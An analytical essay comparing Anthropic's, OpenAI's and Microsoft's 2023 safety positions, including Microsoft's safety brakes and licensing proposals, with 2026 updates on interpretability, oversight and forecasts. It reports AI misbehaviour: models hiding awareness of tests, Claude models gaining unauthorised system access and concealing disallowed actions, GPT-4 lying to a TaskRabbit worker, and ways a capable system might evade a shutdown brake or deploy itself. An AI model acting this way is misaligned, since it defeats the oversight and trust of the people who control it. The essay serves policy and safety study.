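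Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing, much as a programmer might reconstruct how an unknown program works. Anthropic called it "a big, risky bet". Some of its staff had earlier found understandable components in models that process images, and had since extended the approach to small language models. One obstacle was superposition, in which a network appears to store several unrelated concepts in the same components. If the work succeeded, auditors could review a model as they would computer code and look for deception without relying on how the model behaved in a test.

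Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge reliably or in sufficient quantity. Anthropic hopes to turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of good AI supervision. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. A judge unable to solve the problem may still notice when one debater exposes a mistake in the other's argument. AI systems can also generate many difficult test questions, look for bad responses and provide material for retraining.

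In process-oriented learning, developers reward an AI system for how it does a task instead of for the result. If an AI agent learning to run an online shop is rewarded whenever the shop makes money, it may learn that misleading customers is profitable. If reviewers instead reward individual steps, such as the choice of a supplier or the wording of an advertisement, the agent gains nothing from methods they can't understand or don't approve of. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. It also wanted to learn when safety problems arise if developers mix the two kinds of reward.

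Failures of oversight and process-oriented learning could help identify the scenario. If supervision became less reliable with each larger model despite serious effort, this would be evidence that alignment is hard. Success would be less informative, because Anthropic expects that if both approaches go well, its models will seem aligned even on very hard tests. That could happen in either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic. Anthropic thinks distinguishing the two would be almost impossible with other methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

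Anthropic wrote less about its remaining lines of research. It wanted to trace a model's outputs back to its training data, to learn whether a worrying statement repeated something in that data or reflected a settled character. It planned to train deception into small, harmless models and measure how such tendencies grow with scale. Olah thought models might try to deceive people before they could do it well, which would give researchers a chance to catch the behaviour early. Anthropic also studied the effects of AI on society.

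### How the bets stand in 2026

Anthropic has since changed the focus of its largest bet, interpretability. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research into how models think and generalise.

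Changes in the models made this work urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so anyone who reads only its output may miss more of what matters. Claude and other models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed, and investigators wanted to know what a model had been "thinking" when it did so.

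*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that can help answer such questions. A language model represents its current state as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe such a list in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the list from the description alone. They rewarded the pair when the reconstruction was close to the original, so a description did well only if it carried information about the model's state. The training did not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

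They applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This is close to what Anthropic had hoped for in 2023. A good test result means less if the model knew it was being tested, and an auditor who read only its answers would have had no reason to discount the result. But the tool is imperfect, so failing to find hidden thoughts with it is still weak evidence that a model has none, well short of the strong guarantees a full "code review" might have given.

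Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making AGI go well, as Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are more hopeful about reverse-engineering. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons, the basic units of a network, are mostly inactive, easy to describe briefly and predictable.

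Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image model. He reports that 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data. Even if he is right, understanding each neuron is only a first step towards showing that a whole model has no harmful goals.

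Results on scalable oversight are mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which covers the earlier experiments, reports that judges are more accurate when they hear a debate than when they question a single model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also controls for what the judges believed beforehand, so that existing knowledge is not mistaken for an effect of the debate. Human judges improved, but weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some became less accurate. This is a problem for Anthropic's plan because developers will run short of human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, so the question remains open.

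The best evidence for process-oriented learning comes from reward models that score each step of a model's reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this evidence is mostly from mathematics and programming. Reviewers can often check a step in a proof by itself, but an agent doing open-ended work may take many steps whose value becomes clear only much later. The approach therefore has the least support in open-ended work, where Anthropic's argument for it was most attractive.

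*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) points out that companies also stand to gain a great deal from AI that can pursue long-term goals, such as running a business well. Training for such goals rewards a model for acquiring resources and influence. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20% to 25% in early 2024. In late 2025 he still considered it the most worrying route to catastrophe, though developers had not yet done much of it.

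Anthropic's staff do not think the evidence has settled much about which scenario is true. Hubinger considered current models "pretty well aligned" but thought it still very possible that alignment would need an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. The misaligned behaviour researchers had found so far was easy to recognise, and people could still understand what models were doing by reading the record of their work, so researchers had not yet really tested oversight of systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode".

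Others find the same years more reassuring. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, told Transformer that models had absorbed human values fairly well from human writing. He also argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that much would stop working once models far exceeded human ability.

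The events of summer 2026 count against the most optimistic scenario. In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and in a fourth, which the UK AI Security Institute reported, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If existing methods were already largely sufficient, such faults should be rare in a leading model. But people detected these actions, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether a more capable model could hide its goals.

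### Who would act on a warning

Anthropic proposes almost no public institutions in Core Views. It asks companies, policymakers and civil society to put serious effort into planning for transformative AI, and wants both public and private support for safety research. The closest it comes to outside control is a plan to let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's strategy depends on institutions that can understand its evidence and stop development everywhere, including at companies that disagree. Understandably for a text about research, Core Views does not say what those institutions are, what powers they would need or how Anthropic would persuade them. Matuschak, a software researcher, made a related complaint in his published notes on the text, where he found no discussion of how Anthropic would deal with governments, whether other laboratories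 would use its safety research, or how its founders, funders and employees would resist their strong incentives to go faster.

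## Microsoft's position: safety brakes, licences and identity checks

In Core Views, Anthropic relied on public institutions to act on its warnings but did not describe them. Microsoft devoted most of the first part of the Blueprint to such institutions. Smith argues there that people must always be able to control AI, and that the companies that build and run it must answer to the law. He makes five proposals:

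1. Companies and governments should adopt the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had completed four months earlier. The federal government could require suppliers of AI for important decisions to attest that they follow it.
2. AI systems that control critical infrastructure should have safety brakes.
3. The law should place different duties on the companies that provide applications, models and data centres.
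4. Companies should tell the public more about their AI systems, and academic researchers and nonprofits should have better access to computing power and models.
5. Governments, companies and nonprofits should use AI together against problems that new technology brings, such as deceptive fake videos.

Severe dangers come up mainly in the second and third proposals.

### The case for a brake

Smith begins with the printing press, which Europe embraced in the late 1400s and the Ottoman Empire mostly banned. By 1500 people in the Netherlands read more books per head than anyone else, and Smith thinks it is no coincidence that the country soon led in economic innovation. He concludes that a society does best to accept a powerful technology and tame it. The example is weak evidence because Dutch prosperity had many other causes. It also offers little evidence about taming a technology, since the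 press had no safety brake.

The elevator fits Smith's proposal better. In the 1850s people were afraid to get into a metal box hanging from a cable. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, Elisha Otis had his elevator raised above a crowd and cut the cable, and a safety brake caught the car at once. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his September 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Smith (2023) said that city building codes later made such brakes compulsory. He also gives the examples of circuit breakers and the emergency brakes on school buses. In each case engineers added a separate device for emergencies, and the law required it.

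Otis was guarding against one known fault, and he could test his brake by causing it. The designer of an AI brake may have neither advantage, because an AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Stopping an elevator is also fairly safe, since the passengers are stuck but unharmed, whereas suddenly stopping an AI system that runs a city's water supply could itself cause harm.

### Which systems would need one

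Smith wants brakes only on AI that controls the operation of critical infrastructure. The US government already recognised 16 critical sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services, but much of the AI in them is harmless. A power company's customer service chatbot would not need a brake. As a starting point for discussion, he suggests that regulators look for systems that:

- make decisions or carry out actions that affect large networks;
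- handle or control physical inputs and outputs;
- run autonomously, or at least semi-autonomously; and
- could do serious physical, economic or environmental damage on a large scale.

Smith appears to mean that a system must meet all four criteria, which would exclude some dangerous systems. Software that moves payments between banks could do enormous economic harm, but it has no significant physical inputs or outputs. An AI system that only advises control room staff might not count even as semi-autonomous, although busy staff may approve whatever it suggests.

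He then asks governments to define the class of high-risk systems and require developers to build brakes into them. He also wants them to ensure that operators test and monitor each system in the setting where they plan to use it, and to allow these systems to run only in licensed data centres, as a second layer of protection. He says brakes may take different forms, but every system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if it behaves in an unintended way.

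The Blueprint's foreword says operators would build the brake, but its detailed proposal gives that job to developers. Smith settled this in his September testimony, saying that developers would build the brakes and the organisations that deploy the systems would have to prove they can use them. He admitted that relatively few AI systems yet had the kind of control that would call for a brake, but he wanted the rules ready before they became common.

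Smith's standard for testing is that it should be "provable" that people can remain in control at all times. Elsewhere in the Blueprint he says that developers have sometimes discovered the limits of a model's capabilities only by releasing it to users. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that such a model will always behave as intended. An operator could more realistically prove a narrower claim, such as that a switch disconnects the model within two seconds whatever the model is doing.

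### An AI system on an electricity grid

Smith often mentions the electricity grid but does not develop the example. Suppose a power company uses an AI system to balance a regional grid, where supply must match demand every second. The system reads meters and weather forecasts, predicts demand, and orders power plants to raise or lower output. It meets all four criteria because its orders affect a large network, it directs physical machines, it acts without waiting for approval, and a serious mistake could black out a region.

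On a hot evening, a faulty data feed makes demand appear to be falling. The AI orders several plants to cut their output while people are switching on their air conditioners. Demand now exceeds supply, so the frequency of the grid's alternating current starts to drop. Under Smith's second step, the system should now detect the problem and disengage. Monitoring software could do this by rejecting any order to cut output while the frequency is below a set limit. Smith does not define "unintended behavior", so a developer or regulator would have to choose such limits in advance, making them tight enough for the brake to act in time but loose enough that it doesn't keep stopping a system that is working well.

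A person can also apply the safety brake. In his speech at the Blueprint's launch, Smith said that the power company must be able to slow the model down or turn it off. Control room staff who noticed the frequency falling might first limit how far the AI could change each plant's output, then take over themselves.

The first brake might fail because the monitoring software relies on the same faulty feed, or because the command to disengage never gets through. The data centre's operator could then stop the model or cut its connection to the grid. But the staff there would be watching processors and network traffic, so somebody would have to tell them that the grid was in trouble. Smith expects close coordination between the power company, the data centre and regulators, but does not say who could order the second brake if the power company objected. He would also let a power company qualify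 for a licence to run its own data centre. That company would then control both brakes, and one bad decision by its managers could make both fail.

Once either brake has removed the AI, people or simpler software must still balance the grid, but Smith's four steps do not include a fallback. The first version of a similar rule, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212*, required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to include one in their risk management policy. They also had to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to consider the disruption that a shutdown might cause. Legislators later dropped the shutdown requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The enacted law, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025),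 requires a risk management policy, which the operator develops after deploying the system.

At the September hearing, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested a different safeguard, which was to keep a person between a model's output and any grievous harm it could cause (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-154*). This is safer than a brake when there is time to think, because nothing happens until somebody approves it. But a grid needs constant small adjustments, and people could not examine each one, so they would probably end up approving them automatically. A brake suits such a system better, provided that somebody notices the fault in time.

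### Different rules for applications, models and data centres

Smith's third proposal is based on how companies build AI products. An application such as ChatGPT sends a user's request to a model such as GPT-4, which runs on computers in a data centre. Different companies may control these layers, and each company can prevent different kinds of harm.

| Layer | Example from 2023 | Proposed rule |
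|---|---|---|
| Applications | ChatGPT, or a bank's lending software | Existing law, with more AI experts in agencies and courts |
| Highly capable models | GPT-4 | A licence from a new government agency |
| Data centres for these models | Microsoft's facility in Iowa | A separate licence, with continuing duties |

For most applications, Smith wants governments to enforce the laws they already have. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, and it could not defend itself in court by blaming a machine. The agencies that approve drugs and aircraft would keep doing so, but they would need staff who can judge how companies use AI. Smith told senators that he did not want to move the approval of every new drug to an AI agency.

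He thinks highly capable models need new law because their abilities are hard to predict and because some developers will be careless or malicious. Microsoft's proposal was stricter here than OpenAI's. Three days earlier, OpenAI had argued for leaving models like those of 2023 free of licences, whereas Smith uses GPT-4 to illustrate the class he wants to license. He leaves the exact boundary to governments, which could begin with a compute threshold. To get and keep a licence, a developer might have to:

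- notify the regulator before large training runs;
- assess the model's risks, looking especially for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities;
- have experts inside and outside the company test it extensively before release;
- pass several checkpoints along the way; and
- monitor the model after release.

The regulator would also limit how developers could deploy a model, based on its risks and how well users and public bodies could manage them. Developers would share important safety findings with the regulator. Smith hopes that countries will eventually recognise each other's assessments, much as an airliner can fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted on the way.

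The Blueprint is less clear about what a developer could do without a licence. It refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" a model, which suggests that training would need permission. But the only condition it lists for training is advance notice, and its chart of the scheme places the model licence at deployment. At the Senate hearing, Smith compared the licence to a driver's licence and said a company could not make a model available without one. If only release requires a licence, a company could first train a dangerous model and use it internally. In 2026, OpenAI recognised this as a growing risk.

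Smith also softened some of the conditions between May and September. In May he wrote that monitoring after release "will be essential". In September he wrote that it "may also help" and that controls on deployment "may be required", and he added a concern about the effect of licences on open-source models. He still supported licensing in principle, and told senators that it was indispensable for some high-risk uses but would not solve every problem.

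Data centres would need a separate licence because Smith regards them as a good place to enforce the other rules. Training a frontier model requires very many specialised chips, which are hard to hide. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps comply with export controls. It would then have to protect the models from theft and attack, exchange information about threats with developers and the regulator, and be able to apply the second safety brake. It might also have to report any use of computing power large enough to suggest a major training run.

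This method of enforcement works better for training a model than for running one. Smith notes that developers can deploy a finished model on less specialised machines than they needed to train it, and that moving its parameters across a border is trivial. A thief could copy a model out of a licensed data centre and run it in an unlicensed one abroad. In the U.S. Senate hearing, Dally went further and said that no company or country controls a chokepoint in AI development. His employer, Nvidia, sells the chips and had a commercial interest in that view, but his point about other countries is a real difficulty for a national licence. It also supports the strong security duties that Smith proposes, since a licence has more effect if nobody can steal the model.

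### Knowing the cloud, the customer and the content

Smith borrows a rule from banking for the final part of the scheme. Under "know your customer" laws, a bank must verify who its customers are, judge how risky they are and watch their transactions for signs of crime. He would expand this into three duties, which he calls "KY3C".

A developer would have to know its cloud, which means training and running its most capable models only in licensed data centres. It could choose among several suppliers or obtain a licence for its own facility. The requirement is meant to stop attackers from stealing a model or tampering with it through a badly protected data centre.

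Under Smith's proposal, a company would also have to know who its customers are when they use AI for sensitive purposes. Smith usually gives this duty to the company that deals with the customer directly, which might be the model's developer, the maker of an application or the data centre operator. If a company asked for help with experiments on dangerous viruses, for example, the supplier might have to check that it was a real laboratory. Smith leaves open who should collect and keep the information. In his Senate testimony he acknowledged that these checks could conflict with privacy and freedom of expression, and suggested limiting them to the riskiest uses. Identity checks also work less well against a customer with a respectable record and bad intentions.

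The third duty, to know the content, gives the public a right to information. Companies would label video, audio and images that AI had made or altered, perhaps with a watermark or a signed record of where a file came from. Labelling addresses fraud and political deception more than loss of control over a powerful system, so KY3C covers a much wider range of harms than the safety brake.

Smith took the same proposals to Europe in June. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, he pointed out that the European Union's draft AI Act did not expressly require customer checks. He suggested that the G7 countries put safety brakes, model licences and duties for data centres into a voluntary code, and later into their national laws.

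### Could a more capable system work around its brake?

The Blueprint acknowledges that an AI system more capable than people might override its brake, or predict how people would respond at every step and work around them. Smith replies that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. ARC found that neither model could do these things well enough to be dangerous. Smith says this gives "clarity" about the best models of the day, and calls for more research and industry-wide evaluations.

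OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this system, with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC also gave it separate tasks, such as tricking a particular person into revealing information, hiding its traces on a server and hiring people online for small jobs.

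In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When the researchers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. The model was still ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But the episode is relevant to any safety brake that depends on a person, because a system that cannot disable an off switch may still persuade someone not to use it.

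OpenAI was more cautious about the tests than Smith was. It called them preliminary and said ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks. ARC also tested earlier versions of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. Smith's claim of "clarity" therefore went further than the evidence for GPT-4 supported, even for the models of 2023.

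ARC's results are also only indirect evidence about whether a model could defeat a brake on a power grid, because ARC tested for the skills a model would need to survive on the open internet and not against a particular control system. More importantly, the objection concerned future systems more capable than people, so a test of GPT-4 cannot answer it. Smith partly accepts this when he turns to licensing as the way to "get ahead of the future". The brake then depends on licensing, because a regulator would have to discover that a model could evade control before a power company relied on the model. The Blueprint does not say which test result would lead the regulator to refuse a licence.

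The reply is weaker now than it was in 2023. The ARC evaluation team whose tests Smith relied on later became an independent organisation, METR, as the EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)* explains. In 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing.

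This does not show that such a model could defeat a brake on a grid. An agent inside an AI company may have access to many computers and large amounts of code, whereas a power company could limit its system to sending orders to power plants. Smith's proposal offers part of a better reply, because he wants the second brake to be separate from the first. If a switch is on equipment that the model cannot reach, the model's intelligence doesn't help it disable the switch. Otis's brake was similarly independent of the cable. A capable system might still send false readings to the control room so that nobody saw a reason to act, or copy itself elsewhere before anyone used the switch. Designers could reduce the first danger with instruments that the AI cannot alter, and the second by closely restricting its network connections. Both measures remain useful as models improve, whereas a test result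 from early 2023 goes out of date.

### Harm outside infrastructure

Smith's safety brake would apply only to AI that controls infrastructure, so even a perfect brake would not cover most uses of a general model. In OpenAI's tests, for example, specialists compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines for research into nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The model shortened some of this research by several hours without a loss of accuracy. Its longer answers often contained mistakes, and OpenAI said that access to the model was not enough by itself to make a weapon. The brake would not apply to this kind of research, so protection would have to come from Smith's other proposals: testing before release, limits on deployment, and checks on customers.

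A general model can also cause harm that no user intended. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would extend the idea of a brake to the models themselves. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the sponsors cited a recent case in which OpenAI's models autonomously and inadvertently hacked the AI startup Hugging Face. Smith's four criteria would not have required a brake for models like these.

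The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The bill is clearer than the Blueprint about who may overrule a company that refuses to act.

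Shutting down a general model would affect far more people than shutting down a system that controls a single grid. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, and a power company might have built its grid controller on it. An order to stop the model because of a cyberattack elsewhere could also switch off the controller and cause the kind of emergency that Smith's brake was meant to prevent. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers still have not made clear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

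## How grave, how near and how certain the companies said the danger was

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft described the danger from AI quite differently in 2023, as the table shows.

| | February essay | Core Views | May post | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | "Grievous harm to the world", from risks the company would treat as existential | Catastrophe | Existential risk | Large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm |
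| Causes | Misaligned superintelligence, an autocratic regime with a decisive lead, misuse, accidents, an unsafe race | Misaligned systems, innocent mistakes, races between companies or states, economic and political disruption | The power of superintelligence, with no specific cause | Loss of human control over infrastructure, misuse |
| Date | None for harm; AGI soon or far off | None for harm; human-level AI possibly within a decade | None for harm; expert-level AI conceivable within ten years | None |
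| Confidence | Harm "could" happen | Anything from very little chance of disaster to a problem nobody can solve | A "possibility" | Most uses carry no significant risk, but some could |
| Evidence | None for the harm | Scaling laws, faults in existing models, a comparison with chess | Comparisons with nuclear energy and synthetic biology | The history of technology, tests of GPT-4 and Claude |
| Systems of 2023 | Stakes "relatively low" | No "imminent concern" | Risks similar to those of other internet technologies | Not capable enough to evade human oversight |

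No company gave a date or a probability for a catastrophe. The only probability any of them gave was Anthropic's "greater than 10%" for human-level AI within a decade. Only OpenAI described the risk as existential. Anthropic wrote of "catastrophic" results and "dire" consequences but did not mention extinction, although the uncontrollable system in its pessimistic scenario would presumably be just as grave a threat.

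The companies offered little evidence for harm. OpenAI's February essay asserted without evidence that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm. The comparison with nuclear energy in the May post shows that governments sometimes have good reason to act before a disaster, but not that AI is such a case. Anthropic offered the most evidence, noting that developers had already seen models behave dishonestly and express a desire for power, but it claimed only that some of these faults might resemble the problems of human-level AI.

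### Predictions, possibilities and precautions

A company can predict that a catastrophe is likely, claim that nobody can rule one out, or decide to act as if the threat were real. People often confuse these, but they need different kinds of support. A prediction needs evidence that the catastrophe is likely. The claim that nobody can rule one out holds as long as no convincing argument shows it can't happen. Acting as if the threat were real is a decision, so it should be judged by whether it is wise rather than whether it is true.

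None of the three companies predicted a catastrophe. OpenAI referred in May to "the possibility of existential risk", and Anthropic wrote that the results of AI progress "could be" catastrophic. Anthropic used its most confident phrase, "more likely than not", about rapid progress rather than the danger. Its statement that the picture "cannot be confidently dismissed" is also about rapid progress.

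Altman promised that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential", but said in the same sentence that he would be delighted if those who call the risks fictitious turned out to be right. He was committing OpenAI to a precaution without claiming that the sceptics were wrong.

Altman's policy would make sense to someone who put the chance of disaster at 1% or at 50%, so it is very weak evidence of how likely he thought the danger was. Suppose a homeowner pays $1,000 a year to insure a $400,000 house against being destroyed by fire. On average, the insurance pays for itself if the chance of such a fire in a given year is above 1 in 400, and a cautious owner would buy it even if the chance were lower. In general, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C divided by L. If the loss is human extinction,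 even a very small probability can justify an expensive precaution.

Altman's statement that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential is a policy, so the company can keep or break it, but events cannot refute it as they could a prediction. He did not say what the policy would require, which makes a breach hard to identify.

Anthropic also admitted that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, "often laughably so". It said that one or both of the main dangers it described might turn out to be easily solved or no problem at all. It still wanted to err on the side of caution, because underestimating the dangers could be disastrous.

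### Agreement about the systems of 2023

All three companies thought the AI systems of the time did not pose the danger they feared, but their claims differed. In May, OpenAI compared the overall risks of those systems to the risks of other internet technologies. Anthropic said only that the danger was not an "imminent concern", which is consistent with worrying about the next model. Microsoft's Brad Smith relied on tests of one group of dangerous abilities, and still wanted licences for models like GPT-4.

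The companies had a commercial interest in giving this reassurance, since they were selling these systems or preparing to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), repeated it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. GPT-4 showed some ability to deceive when it lied to a TaskRabbit worker, but a single lie in a supervised test is far less serious than the danger in question.

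The warnings were about later systems, and all three companies expected GPT-4 not to cause a catastrophe, so the fact that it didn't is not evidence against the warnings.

### Why Microsoft's danger was different

Smith compared a dangerous AI product to a runaway train. He also recalled that commentators had praised social media for spreading democracy during the Arab Spring, but found five years later that it had become a weapon against democracy. These are serious harms, but a society can survive them, learn from them and add safety features or laws.

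Smith came closest to discussing a larger danger when he considered whether a system more capable than people could override its brake, but he did not discuss what would happen to humanity if it could. This omission is significant because human control of AI is one of the Blueprint's main subjects. Microsoft may have thought extinction too unlikely to discuss, or it may have thought that officials in Washington would find power cuts more persuasive. Nothing in the text shows which. The practical advantage is that readers can accept Smith's proposals even if they reject every argument about extinction. Those who accept such arguments will find the elevator a poor model, because engineers can improve an elevator's brake after an accident but could not improve an AI's brake after extinction.

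### The compute forecast

Anthropic guessed that the compute used to train the largest models would grow about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. According to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow about 3,100-fold in five years. Epoch AI gave a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, which puts Anthropic's guess at the bottom of the range.

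This trend includes the years before Anthropic made its forecast, so it helps to check the forecast against individual models too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, similar to GPT-4. The largest training run it knew of by mid-2026 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That is roughly 30 times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. The growth rate Anthropic forecast would have meant a 25-fold increase in that time, so the forecast was close. Companies usually keep these figures secret, so nobody outside them can say with confidence how large the biggest run since Grok 4 has been.

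Most of the growth in compute has come from spending. Epoch AI reports that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. The forecast for 2028 therefore depends heavily on whether investors keep paying.

The hardware should be available. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. A developer using the whole site for one model could reach 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in about four and a half months, in the spring of 2028, almost exactly five years after Anthropic's forecast.

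But Anthropic's own models have needed much less compute than expected from this trend. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That is at most about six times GPT-4's compute, and some of these models had advanced the state of the art. On LessWrong, backslashN pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

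McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, which Anthropic had left out of its 2023 calculation. The compute forecast has held up well so far, but compute is a poorer guide to capability than the calculation implied. A dangerous ability could therefore arrive earlier than one would expect from compute alone.

### The ten-year forecasts of capability

In 2023, Anthropic forecast human-level AI within ten years, and OpenAI forecast expert-level AI with the output of a huge corporation over the same period. Both forecasts run to 2033, and less than four years have passed.

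On tests with clear answers, AI has already made much of the progress that both forecasts described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, said the model had used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Greg Brockman, who co-wrote the May post, said AGI had arrived.

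Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, was a little more cautious about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. By this definition he called the model "almost" AGI, because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition is close to Anthropic's 2023 phrase, human-level performance "at most intellectual tasks". He noted that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

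Whole pieces of professional work are harder for AI than test questions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task when a colleague tried something similar in February. The next generation of models came out within weeks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee.

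Hong and her co-authors explain why ordinary benchmarks can make AI models look more capable than they are. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than what people can do. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

The part of OpenAI's forecast about productive work is hard to check because OpenAI did not say how to count it. A single system that could run a huge company would be remarkable, but millions of ordinary AI agents might together produce as much without any one of them being able to run such a company. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If their output is counted together, AI systems could pass the level in OpenAI's forecast well before 2033.

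No outcome could strictly prove either forecast wrong, because an event with a 10% probability usually doesn't happen and almost anything is "conceivable". But the evidence so far suggests that both companies worded their forecasts too cautiously, and that Anthropic was right to ask governments to prepare.

OpenAI made a more specific forecast in November 2025, which was again too cautious. It expected AI to be able to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By September 2026, it had reported that its models had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

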